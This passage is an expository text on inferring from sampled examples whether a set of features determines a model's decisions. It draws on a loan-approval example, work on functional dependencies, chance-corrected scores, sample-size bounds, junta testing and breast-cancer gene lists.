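The same test works for a single decision. Amgoud and colleagues call a set of an input's feature values a sample-based explanation of its output if every input in the sample with those values has that same output. Checking an explanation takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. The same check over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

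A program can also quickly find an explanation with no superfluous values. It starts with all the values of the input, tries to remove each in turn, and restores any value whose removal makes the check fail. But the result can depend on the order of removal, which depends on how the columns are arranged. For the refused applicant, a program that tries to remove U first ends with D = 1 and I = 0, which is the bank's real reason. If it tries D first and then I, it ends with the false explanation, U = 1.

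A program could instead report every explanation, but then some of them conflict, as U = 1 for the refusal and D = 0 for an acceptance do in the loan sample. Amgoud and colleagues prove that careful selection cannot always remove such conflicts. They consider four requirements:

- An explanation uses only values that the input actually has.
- Every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
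- Explanations of different outputs never fit the same input.
- No explanation contains a value that the sample does not require.

No method can meet all four on every sample. The proof is a table with three rows:

| f₁ | f₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | B |
| 0 | 0 | C |

The first row's output cannot be due to f₁ = 0 alone, because the third row shares that value and has output C. So the only explanation without a superfluous value is f₂ = 1. By the same reasoning, the only such explanation for the second row is f₁ = 1. The untested input (1, 1) has both values, so it would have to get outputs A and B at once.

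Amgoud and colleagues would give up the last requirement and tolerate some unnecessary detail. They argue that the law in some places entitles people to an explanation, and that when explanations contradict each other, some must be wrong. One of their methods keeps only what they call irrefutable explanations, those that don't conflict with any other explanation valid on the sample.

Amgoud and colleagues tried this on a well-known table of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. The shortest explanations are that the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk and that the crow is a bird because it has feathers. No animal in the table has feathers and gives milk, but the explanations don't rule one out. They conflict because such an animal would be both a mammal and a bird. Their irrefutable explanation for the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features, including that it has four legs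 and is not venomous.

In the loan sample, the irrefutable explanation of the refusal is the whole row (D = 1, I = 0 and U = 1). Any shorter explanation would be compatible with D = 0, I = 1 or U = 0, each of which is sufficient for acceptance in the sample. The explanation of the third applicant's acceptance is D = 0 and U = 0. Only two inputs fit this explanation, and the analyst has already tested both, so the method avoids error here by making no predictions about untested inputs.

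This test does not always avoid error, and "irrefutable" is too strong a word for an explanation that passes it. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 when its two features differ, the false explanation counts as irrefutable because nothing in the two-row sample conflicts with it.

Another of their methods fits a decision tree to the sample without errors and then explains the tree. For the zoo, the tree gives shorter explanations: the antelope is a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers and gives no milk. These explanations can't conflict, because they are true explanations of a single model, the tree. But many trees fit the sample, and the choice among them is arbitrary with respect to the original model.

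Amgoud and colleagues show that for any consistent selection of explanations, some model agrees with the whole sample and makes all the selected explanations true for every input. In the loan sample, the explanations U = 1 for the refusal and U = 0 for the acceptances are consistent, and they are true of a model that refuses all urban applicants. The explanations D = 1 with I = 0 for the refusal, and D = 0 or I = 1 for the acceptances, are also consistent, and they are true of the bank's model. An analyst who prefers one of these selections is guessing which model the bank uses.

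### Claims about the sample alone

An analyst can avoid the guess by limiting the claim to the sample. "Among these four applicants, the bank refused exactly those from urban branches" is true, and a fifth applicant cannot make it false. An and Cao likewise limit their explanations, which they call relative keys, to a given set of cases, the context. Finding the smallest relative key is NP-complete, but they report algorithms about a hundred times faster than existing ones in tests on nine datasets with seven explainers. They have algorithms for a fixed context and for one that keeps growing.

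Such claims are useful when the question is only about the recorded cases. If a regulator asks how a bank treated last year's applicants, those applicants are the whole input space, and a complete table of them can prove that a feature set is determining. The regulator doesn't need access to the model, and the bank can check the claim against its own files. If the bank refused every urban applicant that year and accepted everyone else, the regulator has good reason to investigate, whatever rule the model was following.

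Database software uses accidental rules in a similar way. Mannila and Räihä point out that when somebody runs a query, the table may satisfy dependencies that its designer never declared, and a program can use them to answer the query faster. Those dependencies don't have to hold later, as long as the program checks them again before relying on them.

The refused applicant, however, wants to know what to do differently. The relative key U = 1 might lead the applicant to try a non-urban branch, but the model would refuse that application too. The new application is outside the record, so a claim about the record cannot be used to predict its outcome. The danger with relative keys is that people will leave out "among these applicants" when they repeat the explanation.

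### Allowing for chance

People who do want to go beyond the sample can at least ask how easily a feature set would have passed by luck. The usual way to do this replaces the verdict of pass or fail with a score. Let Y be the output and X a set of features. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) measures how uncertain the output is. It is 0 if the output never varies and greatest if all outputs are equally common. H(Y|X) is the average entropy within the groups that X creates, with larger groups counting for more. The fraction of information is

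F(X; Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty that disappears once somebody knows X. It is 1 if X determines Y and 0 if the two are independent. Unlike the pass-or-fail test, it can also express that a feature set nearly determines the output.

People have to estimate F from a sample, and the estimate is too high on average. Mandros, Boley and Vreeken (2017) demonstrate this in *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies* with 1,000 rows of random data. The five features and the output each have four possible values and are all independent of one another, so the true F is 0 for every feature set. But the estimate rises as they add features. If all values are equally common, it averages about 0.003 for one feature and about 0.7 for all five.

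The cause is again that a row passes automatically when no other row has the same combination of feature values. Five features with four values each allow 1,024 combinations, more than there are rows, so over a third of the rows will have a unique combination. The output in a group of one row has an entropy of 0, whatever process produced it, so each of these rows counts as perfectly explained.

Mandros and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average F over all possible shuffles of the outputs among the rows from the observed F. Shuffling leaves the groups and the number of times each output occurs unchanged, but it breaks any real connection between groups and outputs, so the average is the F expected by chance for groups of these sizes. A table of 1,000 rows has too many shuffles to try, so they calculate the average from the probability of each possible count of each output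 in each group.

In the loan sample there are only four shuffles that matter, because the single refusal can land on any of the four rows:

| Feature set | F in the sample | Average F after shuffling | Corrected score | F over all eight inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| U | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| D, U | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| D, I | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correction works as intended, but it still ranks the useless feature, U, first and the true determining set, {D, I}, last. {D, I} scores 0 because every shuffle would also give it a perfect F, so its perfect F in the sample is no evidence for it. U scores 0.64 because it has a perfect F in the sample and three of the four shuffles would give it a lower one, but the rows were picked to produce that result. A low corrected score means that the sample provides little evidence for the set, but that isn't evidence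 against it.

In a larger example, Mandros and colleagues took 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards, with the nine cells as features and the result for one player as the output. The best set by corrected score was the four corners and the centre, with an F of 0.61 and a corrected score of 0.45. This makes sense because those cells lie on more winning lines than the others. All nine cells together determine the result by the rules of the game, but the full set has a corrected score of 0 because no two of the boards are the same.

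The correction always grows as features are added, so the score favours small sets unless the data are plentiful. Across 42 standard datasets, averaging about 2,800 rows and 24 columns, the best sets averaged four features. Mandros and colleagues say that maximising the uncorrected F would have produced very large sets. They doubt that a table of only 82 semiconductor materials, for which the best set had two features, could reliably support a larger set.

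### Which score to use

*Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 scores of this kind, twelve from the literature and two of the team's own. It focuses on tables where data-entry errors create a few exceptions to a true rule. A good score should rank such rules above pairs of columns with no real connection.

One of their examples comes from a table of computer science publications. The full title of a conference volume determines its abbreviation, apart from errors, but a paper's title does not determine its type, because people sometimes republish a conference paper as a journal article under the same title. Most titles occur only once in the table, so there are few chances for an exception. A common score, the largest share of rows one can keep without violating the rule, is 0.9983 for the true rule and 0.9994 for the false one.

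Parciak and colleagues also generated thousands of artificial tables, some with a real rule and some random. As the values on the left-hand side became closer to unique, most scores could no longer separate the two kinds. Going from one left-hand column to five raised the ratio of distinct combinations to rows from 0.006 to 0.91, so this problem affects nearly anyone who tests larger feature sets. Three scores still separated the tables well, and all three adjust for the number of groups or for the result expected by chance.

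They then tested the scores on ten real tables. Two people had read through 1,170 candidate rules and decided which were meaningful. The scores had to find 17 true but imperfect rules among 1,229 candidates, and Parciak and colleagues rated each ranking on a scale where 1 means that every true rule comes first:

| Score | Ranking quality | Average time per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of information | 0.415 | 0.09 seconds |
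| Corrected by subtraction, as in Mandros and colleagues | 0.494 | 346 seconds |
| Same correction, rescaled so that a perfect rule gets 1 | 0.971 | 346 seconds |
| µ⁺ | 0.946 | 0.10 seconds |

They recommend µ⁺, which is almost as accurate as the best score and thousands of times faster. It starts from the probability that two random draws from the same group have the same output. With N rows in K groups, the average of this probability over all shuffles is

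q + (1 − q)(K − 1)/(N − 1),

where q is the probability that two random draws from the whole table have the same output. No shuffling is necessary. Feature D in the loan sample shows how it works. The observed probability is 0.75, q is 0.625, and the formula also gives 0.75, so D does exactly as well as chance and µ⁺ is 0.

This recommendation does not carry over to feature sets that explain every output. The rescaled scores divide the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. A set that explains every output achieves the largest improvement, so it scores 1 however weak the evidence. When chance alone would also give a perfect result, the score is 0/0, which Parciak and colleagues set to 1 by convention. U, {D, U} and {D, I} would therefore all get 1. This is not a problem in their study, which looked only for rules with exceptions. An analyst choosing among sets that all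 explain every output needs the subtracted version, even though it ranked the imperfect rules badly.

On their real tables, they also tested only rules with a single column on the left. They argue that the results should extend to larger sets of columns, since every score treats a combination of columns as one column. That seems right for the scores themselves, but the large number of sets to try is a separate problem.

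These corrections apply to one feature set at a time, but analysts usually search through many and report the best. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the decision and is 0 or 1 at random for each applicant. It has a one in eight chance of separating the refused applicant from the other three. An analyst with 50 such features can expect about six of them to explain all four outputs, each with the same corrected score as U, 0.64. For a fairer comparison, the analyst could repeat the whole search on shuffled outputs and record the best score each time. With 50 random features, nearly every shuffle would also include a feature that explains all four outputs.

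## How many random examples are needed

Shuffling the outputs shows how easily a search could succeed by luck on an existing sample. An analyst still planning a sample wants to know how many examples it would take to make a false feature set fail.

Suppose the analyst's rule is that the bank refuses urban applicants and accepts everyone else, and that this is wrong for at least 1% of applicants. The probability that the rule correctly predicts all the bank's decisions for 300 random applicants is then at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, a rule with an error rate of at least ε correctly predicts all the outputs for m random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εm), regardless of the number of features.

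This reasoning fails for the claim that U determines the decision, because that claim predicts nothing about any single applicant. Akutsu and Takasu (1993), in *Inferring Approximate Functional Dependencies from Example Data*, ran into the same problem with databases. It makes no sense to ask whether one row is consistent with a functional dependency, so they could not use the standard theory of learning from examples without changing it. Only a pair of rows that agree on the feature set can contradict a dependency.

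### The birthday argument

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs. The same counting works for feature sets. A set of k binary features has 2ᵏ possible combinations of values. If all of them are equally likely, two random examples agree with probability 1/2ᵏ, and m examples form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of agreeing pairs is

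m(m − 1)/2 ÷ 2ᵏ.

With 1,000 examples there are 499,500 pairs. We can expect about 488 of them to agree when k = 10, but only about 0.5 when k = 20.

With m random examples and k features, the chance that at least one pair agrees on every feature is at least 1 − exp(−m(m − 1)/(2 × 2ᵏ)). *Towards Better Bounds for Finding Quasi-Identifiers* (Hildebrant, Le and colleagues, 2022) also uses this textbook bound. For 1,000 examples and 20 features, it gives 38%. In the other 62% of samples, no two examples agree on all 20 features, so the feature set passes whatever the model does. The number of examples needed for an even chance of at least one agreeing pair doubles with every two extra features, from about 1,200 for 20 features to 39,000 for 30 and 1.2 million for 40.

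Real features are rarely so evenly spread, and Hildebrant and colleagues note that uneven probabilities only make agreement more likely. Suppose each of 20 independent features equals 1 for only 10% of applicants. A sample of 1,000 then has about 9,400 agreeing pairs instead of 0.5. However, 78% of those pairs consist of two applicants with a 0 on every feature, so the extra pairs mostly retest the claim on the most common kind of applicant.

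Only some agreeing pairs are violating pairs. If the features have nothing to do with the output and both outputs are equally common, about half of the agreeing pairs are violating pairs. If 1% of the examples in every group have the unusual output, about 2% of the agreeing pairs are violating pairs.

### Sampling rows from a large table

Database researchers studied this question in the 1990s because they wanted to check a sample of rows instead of a whole table. Akutsu and Takasu measured how false a dependency is by the smallest fraction of rows, ε, whose deletion would make it true. A false dependency is hardest to catch when its violations come in separate pairs of rows, because the sample then has to include both rows of some pair.

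A table of R rows can contain εR such pairs. A random sample of m rows includes both rows of any given pair with a probability of about (m/R)², so we can expect it to catch εm²/R pairs, and the chance that it catches none is about e^(−εm²/R). To bring that chance down to δ, the sample needs about

m = √(R ln(1/δ) / ε)

rows. With 100,000 rows, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is about 4,800. Akutsu and Takasu built a table of exactly this kind and drew 500 random samples of each size they tried. They found that about 4,700 rows were enough, while the bound they could prove required 9,900.

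The required sample grows with the square root of the number of rows, so a table with a hundred times as many rows needs a sample only ten times as large. But for a model with 100 binary features, the complete table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and even the square root of that is about 10¹⁵. This is the worst case, in which each mixed group contains only two rows. Ten features divide the same table into 1,024 very large groups, and the sample size then depends on the number of groups instead of the number of rows.

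Searching through many dependencies requires a larger sample. For a table with ten columns and R rows, a total error of 1% and 99% confidence, Akutsu and Takasu's bound is about 7,500√R rows, which is more than the table contains unless it has over 57 million. They say the bound is not optimal because it ignores how the dependencies relate to one another. In a database, a sample can still be useful without such a guarantee. *A Survey on Sampling and Profiling over Big Data* (2020) describes how a program can use a sample to discard false dependencies. The program can then check the remaining dependencies against all the rows, but an analyst with a sample of a model's outputs has no full table to check against.

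The size of the sample also depends on what people mean by a small error. Kivinen and Mannila (1995), in *Approximate inference of functional dependencies from relations*, defined three measures, which Parciak and colleagues include in their comparison. For the false claim that U determines the bank's decision, they give these results over all eight inputs:

| Measure | Error of U → Output |
|---|---|
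| Chance that two random rows, possibly the same one, form a violating pair | 19% |
| Fraction of rows that belong to some violating pair | 100% |
| Smallest fraction of rows to delete | 25% |

*TANE* (Huhtala, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 1999), a widely used program for finding dependencies, uses the last of these measures, as do Akutsu and Takasu. Kivinen and Mannila proved in *The Power of Sampling in Knowledge Discovery* (1994) that, depending on the measure, the necessary sample either grows with the square root of the number of rows or does not depend on that number.

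The measure based on pairs can make a worthless feature set look excellent. Suppose a coin flip decides each output in a model's complete table. Any 20 of the model's 100 features are then useless for predicting the output, and making them determine it would require deleting nearly half of the table. Yet only about one pair in two million is a violating pair, because so few pairs agree on 20 features.

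Motwani and Xu (2008) studied near-keys, which are sets of columns that distinguish at least a fraction 1 − ε of all pairs of rows. Privacy researchers care about these because someone could use a small near-key to identify people in published data. Motwani and Xu's method draws random pairs of rows and keeps only the column sets that distinguish every pair drawn. A set that fails to distinguish more than a fraction ε of all pairs has a probability of at most e^(−εr) of distinguishing all r random pairs. A table with c columns has 2ᶜ sets of columns, so a number of pairs proportional to c/ε is enough to eliminate every such set with high probability.

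Hildebrant and colleagues reduced the sample to c/√ε rows by comparing every sampled row with every other. With 50 columns and ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constant factors, Motwani and Xu need 500,000 pairs of rows, while Hildebrant and colleagues need 5,000 rows, which form about 12.5 million pairs. The proof is much harder because these pairs share rows. Hildebrant and colleagues also show that a bad set that divides the rows into groups of equal size is not necessarily the hardest to catch.

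They also prove that c/√ε is the best possible sample size for random samples if the chance of any mistake has to be as small as e^(−c). A group containing 1% of the rows contains about 0.01% of all pairs, and a sample misses all of these pairs if it includes fewer than two of the group's rows. If the analyst accepts a fixed chance of a mistake, such as 10%, the best sample size is still an open question.

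A near-key can distinguish almost all pairs of rows without uniquely identifying any row. For example, in a table of a million rows, a column with 10,000 equally common values distinguishes 99.99% of pairs, but every row shares its value with 99 others.

### The exact price of finding k features

Computer scientists would call the bank's model a 2-junta. A k-junta is a function of n binary features whose output depends on at most k of them, so it has a determining set of at most k features. In *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025) worked out, up to a constant factor, how many random examples it takes to find such a set.

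In junta testing, the analyst has to accept every k-junta and reject every function that is ε-far from being one, meaning that every k-junta differs from it on more than a fraction ε of random inputs. In feature selection, the analyst already knows that the model is a k-junta and has to name k features from which some function can predict the model's output with an error rate below ε. In both tasks, the analyst has to succeed with probability at least 3/4, whatever distribution the examples come from.

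There is an obvious method for both. The analyst goes through every set of k features and discards those with a violating pair in the sample. If any set is left, the analyst accepts the model as a junta, or names that set. If none is left, the analyst rejects. Beretta and colleagues prove that this method needs as few examples as any other, up to a constant factor, and that the number for both tasks is

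(1/ε) × ( √(2ᵏ ln C(n, k)) + ln C(n, k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n.

The first term comes from the same birthday argument, adjusted for the number of sets searched. If the groups of a false set contain both outputs in equal proportions, the expected number of violating pairs is about m²/(4 × 2ᵏ), and the chance of finding none is roughly e^(−m²/(4 × 2ᵏ)). The analyst therefore needs a few times √(2ᵏ) examples to refute one such set. To refute all C(n, k) sets, the analyst needs enough examples to bring the chance of missing any particular one below 1/C(n, k). This requires m²/(4 × 2ᵏ) to exceed ln C(n, k), so m must exceed twice the first term.

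The second term arises because each example provides only one yes-or-no output. Consider the functions that output 1 when an odd number of some k chosen features equal 1. There are C(n, k) of them, and each new output eliminates only about half of those remaining, so it takes about log₂ C(n, k) examples to single one out. With 100 features, this term is larger than the first only for k up to 3.

The division by ε accounts for feature sets that fail only on a rare kind of input. Suppose a feature set fails only among the 2% of applicants who have defaulted before. The other 98% form many agreeing pairs, but none that violate the claim, so the analyst needs fifty times as many examples to collect the same number of useful ones.

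For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets, and the natural logarithm of this is 30.5. Multiplying by 2¹⁰ gives about 31,200, whose square root is 177, and adding 30.5 gives 207. For k = 20 the logarithm is 47.7 and the total is about 7,100. The table compares these numbers with the cost of learning the whole function, again without constant factors:

| k | Examples to find the features | Examples to learn the function |
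|---|---|---|
| 10 | 207/ε | 1,050/ε |
| 20 | 7,100/ε | 1,050,000/ε |

With ε = 0.01, finding 20 features takes about 710,000 examples. The constants in Beretta and colleagues' proof would make these numbers much larger. For k = 10, they give about 8,200/ε, forty times the number in the table. A typical model probably needs a number somewhere in between, since a proof that covers every distribution has to allow for the worst one.

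The gap between the two columns of the table helps people who want explanations, because an analyst can identify 20 features long before seeing most of their million combinations. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) had already proved that recognising a junta takes far fewer examples than learning one, but it did not find the exact number.

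It was also unclear whether looking for violating pairs was the best approach. An analyst might gather statistical evidence against all the sets at once without finding a violating pair for each. In a related problem, testing whether a function outputs 1 on at most k inputs, a statistical estimate does need fewer examples than a search for a contradiction. Beretta and colleagues rule out such a shortcut for juntas. They choose k features at random, along with a random function of them that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, and show that with too few examples the outputs look almost exactly like coin flips. No statistic can then reliably tell the junta from a function that has no small determining set.

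Even with enough examples, the theorem guarantees only a set that works on all but a fraction ε of inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, a small enough ε makes the answer exact, because two different k-juntas disagree on at least a fraction 1/2ᵏ of inputs. For k = 10, ε must be below 1/1,024, for which the formula gives about 212,000 examples. But the analyst has to know beforehand that the model is a 10-junta. A model that depends on only ten features except at one input out of 2¹⁰⁰ would look like a 10-junta, because a random sample would almost certainly miss that input.

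The obvious method is also slow because it has to check every feature set. Beretta and colleagues cite results suggesting that no method could be much faster for every distribution of inputs, though faster methods exist when all inputs are equally likely.

### How many false sets survive a search

The model with coin flips for outputs shows what happens when the sample is too small. Its output depends on all 100 of its binary features, so every smaller set is false. An analyst draws 1,000 inputs uniformly at random and looks for feature sets that explain every output in the sample.

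Take a set of 15 features. It has 32,768 combinations, so we can expect 499,500/32,768 ≈ 15.2 agreeing pairs. Half of these should be violating pairs, or about 7.6. The chance that there are none is about e^(−7.6), or one in 2,000. But there are 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 15 features from 100, so on average over 10¹⁴ of these sets explain all 1,000 outputs. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

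| Features in the set | Number of sets | Violating pairs expected per set | Chance that one set survives | Survivors expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 244 | below 10⁻⁹⁰ | practically none |
| 12 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 61 | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 13 | 7.1 × 10¹⁵ | 30 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 400 |
| 15 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 7.6 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.24 | 0.79 | 4 × 10²⁰ |

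The strength of the evidence drops abruptly between 12 and 13 features. A set of 10 features that explained all the outputs would be excellent evidence that those features matter, even after a search through trillions of sets, but a set of 13 would be no evidence. An analyst who looks for the smallest explanation of this model will probably find a false one with about 13 features.

Adding examples has an equally abrupt effect. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to about 2,300 examples raises the expected number of violating pairs for a set of 15 features to 40, and fewer than one false set of that size should then fit all the examples.

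Ranking feature sets by score does not solve the problem. *Top-k Approximate Functional Dependency Discovery* (2026) proposes returning a fixed number of the highest-scoring dependencies so that users don't have to choose a threshold. This keeps the output short, but a program that always returns ten dependencies will also return ten for the coin-flip model.

### Lists of cancer genes

Medical researchers had this problem when they searched for genes whose activity predicts whether breast cancer will return. Different groups published lists with almost no genes in common. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2004) report in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* that one group's list of 456 genes and another's list of 231 shared only 17, and that another pair of lists shared two. They also reanalysed a single dataset and found that the list depended strongly on which patients they used to select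 it, and that many other lists would have predicted equally well.

In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) calculated that two breast cancer studies would each need several thousand patients for their gene lists to share half of their genes.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy of a prognostic gene signature*, pooled eight datasets into one with 1,372 patients, repeatedly drew random groups of patients from it, and compared the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each group. On average, two lists shared 1.3% of their genes with 100 patients per group and 16.6% with 600. The larger figure fits Ein-Dor and colleagues' estimate that an overlap of 20% would take 500 to 800 patients. Lists from two separate studies of 600 patients would probably overlap less, because two random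 groups of 600 from the same 1,372 patients have about 260 patients in common and separate studies would not.

The predictions were much more stable than the lists. With 200 patients, predictors built from different groups agreed on 91% of new patients, and with 300 they agreed on 95%. Kim concludes that the right sample size depends on the aim of the study. Finding out which genes matter takes far more patients than making a prediction. A doctor who only wants a prediction may not care which list it comes from, since many genes vary together and one can replace another.

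None of these lists comes close to determining the outcome. Kim's best predictor was wrong for about 35% of patients, compared with half for guessing. The predictors matched one another much more often than they matched the patients' actual outcomes. A claim that 100 genes determine whether cancer returns would be false if two patients with the same values had different outcomes. But exact values of gene activity almost never recur, so no study of this size could test the claim in that form. A predictor is easier to test because each new patient's outcome can contradict it.

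### New examples and repeated splits

The analyst can correct much of the error that searching introduces by testing the result on held-out examples, which are set aside before the search begins. Suppose the analyst of the coin-flip model picks one of the 10¹⁴ surviving sets of 15 features and tests it on 1,000 held-out examples. The test should compare these examples with one another and with the original 1,000. This gives about 46 new agreeing pairs, half of which should be violating pairs. The false set therefore has only about one chance in nine billion of surviving again.

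This works only if the analyst chooses the set before looking at the held-out outputs. If the analyst instead tests all 10¹⁴ surviving sets on the held-out sample, about 14,000 will pass, and the procedure amounts to searching with a sample of 2,000.

A held-out sample also can't reliably rule out a false feature set when it adds too few agreeing pairs. For a false set of 20 features, the same 1,000 held-out examples add about 1.4 agreeing pairs, and the set passes about half the time.

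One way around this is to turn the feature set into a rule that predicts the output. If an analyst thinks that D and I determine the bank's decision, they can propose that the bank refuses exactly the applicants with D = 1 and I = 0. A single held-out applicant can contradict this rule, so if it predicts 300 of them without error, the analyst can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. D and I would then be enough to predict at least 99% of decisions. 300 applicants would still be enough if the rule used 20 features instead of two. The difficulty is finding the right rule. If this one fails, D and I may still determine the decision in some other way.

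All of this applies only to inputs from the same source as the examples. If nobody with a past default applied last year, the rule "accept everyone" would make no errors on held-out applicants from that year.

Another common check is to repeat the analysis on many random parts of the same sample. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer Capture the Same Biological Processes?* explains that a single split into training and test patients is not enough, because the same patients can be split in a huge number of ways and a published success rate may come from an unusually lucky split. When researchers repeated the splits, the success rates of many studies turned out to be too optimistic. Repetition also shows whether the choice of features depends on a few particular examples.

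Repeating the test on parts of a sample cannot correct a sample that is misleading as a whole. Removing rows cannot create a violating pair, so a feature set that passes on the whole sample passes on every part of it. If the loan analyst leaves out each of the four applicants in turn, U explains the remaining outputs all four times, while D alone and I alone each do so only twice. An analyst who ranked single features by this count would put U first.

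## When inputs rarely repeat: continuous features and text

So far, the loan example has recorded income only as high or low. Suppose the analyst's records give it in pounds instead, and the model counts £40,000 or more as high:

| D | Income | U | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £18,250 | 1 | refused |
| 0 | £52,400 | 0 | accepted |
| 0 | £21,730 | 0 | accepted |
| 1 | £47,900 | 0 | accepted |

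The first and third applicants have different exact incomes, so they no longer form a violating pair against income, and income alone now explains all four outputs. But the model still uses the default record. Recording income more precisely has removed the evidence that income alone does not determine the output.

More applicants will not bring it back if they all have different incomes. To fit the data, a function only has to give the right output at each recorded income, and it can do anything in between. If the bank reports risk scores, there is even a single smooth formula that fits them all. For applicants with different incomes x₁, …, xₙ and scores y₁, …, yₙ, it is

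p(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ).

At x = xᵢ, the product that multiplies yᵢ equals 1 and every other product contains a factor of 0, so p(xᵢ) = yᵢ. The formula would fit just as well if the bank had assigned its scores at random.

One more applicant could refute the claim, but only if that person earns exactly £18,250 and has no past default, or earns exactly £21,730 and has a past default. An analyst who cannot query the model has to wait for such an applicant.

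### Long texts and exact incomes

This problem depends on how often values repeat, so it can arise even with a feature that is not continuous, such as income in whole pounds. By the birthday argument, if 50,000 different incomes are equally common, a sample of 1,000 applicants should contain about ten pairs with the same income. Recording the pence as well makes 5 million possible incomes and lowers the expected number of pairs to about 0.1.

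Text is discrete too, yet long messages almost never repeat. Even if people chose each of 20 words from only ten equally likely options, there would be 10²⁰ possible messages, and a sample would need about twelve billion messages to have an even chance of containing a repeat. Suppose someone claims that a user's latest message determines whether a chatbot refuses, whatever came earlier in the conversation. Testing this requires finding the same message after different earlier exchanges. In records of real conversations, that is possible for "hello" and "thanks", but hardly ever for a message that the chatbot might refuse.

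Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study how precisely someone can estimate the average outcome for given feature values without any assumptions about the data. They show that the precision depends on the number of distinct values. Let M be the number of distinct values needed to cover most of the probability, and n the sample size. If M is much larger than n², probably no value appears twice, and discrete features behave just like continuous ones. No confidence interval valid for every distribution can then shrink towards zero width. If M is much smaller than n², the width can shrink in proportion to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). This is possible even when M is larger than n and most values never appear in the sample. The limit on precision applies only if the outcome varies among inputs with the same feature values. The bank's decisions vary among people with the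 same low income because some of them have defaulted.

### Bins and tolerances

When inputs rarely repeat, analysts usually treat nearby values as equal. If they divide each feature into ten bins, k features make 10ᵏ cells. In a sample of 1,000 examples spread evenly over the cells, about 500 pairs share a cell when k = 3, but only about 0.5 when k = 6. Using a tolerance instead works no better. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and two values count as equal when they differ by at most 0.05, the expected number of matching pairs is about 460 when k = 3 and 0.4 when k = 6.

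Bins separate some close neighbours, such as £39,999 and £40,001 if a bin ends at £40,000. A tolerance avoids this, but the rows no longer fall into separate groups. With a tolerance of £500, an income of £30,400 matches both £30,000 and £30,800, which do not match each other. A program therefore has to compare pairs of rows instead of looking for mixed groups.

Database researchers have built tolerances into the dependencies themselves. *Distance-based Data Cleaning* (2020) defines a metric functional dependency as one that requires any two rows with the same values on X to have values of A within a distance δ of each other. This helps people merge records from sources where the same thing is written slightly differently. But the tolerance applies only to the output column, so it creates no new agreeing pairs. Differential dependencies, the subject of *Discovery of Approximate Differential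 Dependencies* (2013), also allow a tolerance on the determining columns. For example, the loan analyst could claim that any two applicants with the same default record and incomes within £500 of each other get scores within 0.05 of each other.

A near pair can refute that claim without refuting the original one. Take two applicants with a past default, one earning £39,900 and the other £40,100. The bank refuses one and accepts the other because the model's cutoff lies between their incomes, but D and income together still determine every decision. Ten equal bins from £0 to £100,000 would happen to separate these two applicants, but eight would not, and an analyst who does not know the cutoff cannot choose the bins to fit it.

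For a yes-or-no decision, a smaller tolerance does not remove the problem. Suppose any two applicants with the same default record and incomes within £500 had to get the same decision. We could then go from £20,000 to £60,000 in steps of £500 without the decision ever changing, so only a model that ignores income would satisfy the rule.

The analyst can still learn something by shrinking the tolerance and tracking the share of near pairs that have different outputs. Suppose half of the applicants have defaulted and half have a low income, independently of each other. For D and income together, the share of near pairs with different decisions falls towards zero, because a shrinking share of them have incomes on opposite sides of the cutoff. For income alone, it stays at about a quarter. However, the near pairs run out as the tolerance shrinks, and the analyst does not know how small the tolerance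 needs to be.

### A limit on how fast the score can change

A numerical score may change gradually, and then near pairs are stronger evidence. Suppose the features in S determine the score through some function g. This function is L-Lipschitz, in the definition that Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses, if

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖

for all u and v, where ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them. Now take two inputs at a distance of 0.05 on the features in S, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. If L = 10, scores at that distance can differ by at most 0.5, so S does not determine the score. If L = 20, they can differ by as much as 1, and the claim survives.

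This pair is compatible only with an L of at least 14. No sample can show that 14 is enough, because the score may change faster between the sampled inputs. If no pair in the sample breaks a given limit, some function within that limit fits every row, for instance g(u) = minᵢ (yᵢ + L‖u − uᵢ‖). The analyst therefore has to get the limit from outside the sample. Lee and Barber describe similar earlier results on confidence intervals. When statisticians know how smooth a function of d features is, they can build intervals that shrink as the sample grows, but without that knowledge they cannot make the intervals shrink as fast. Even with a known limit L, the width shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of examples. Halving the width takes 8 times as many examples for one feature and 4,096 times as many for ten.

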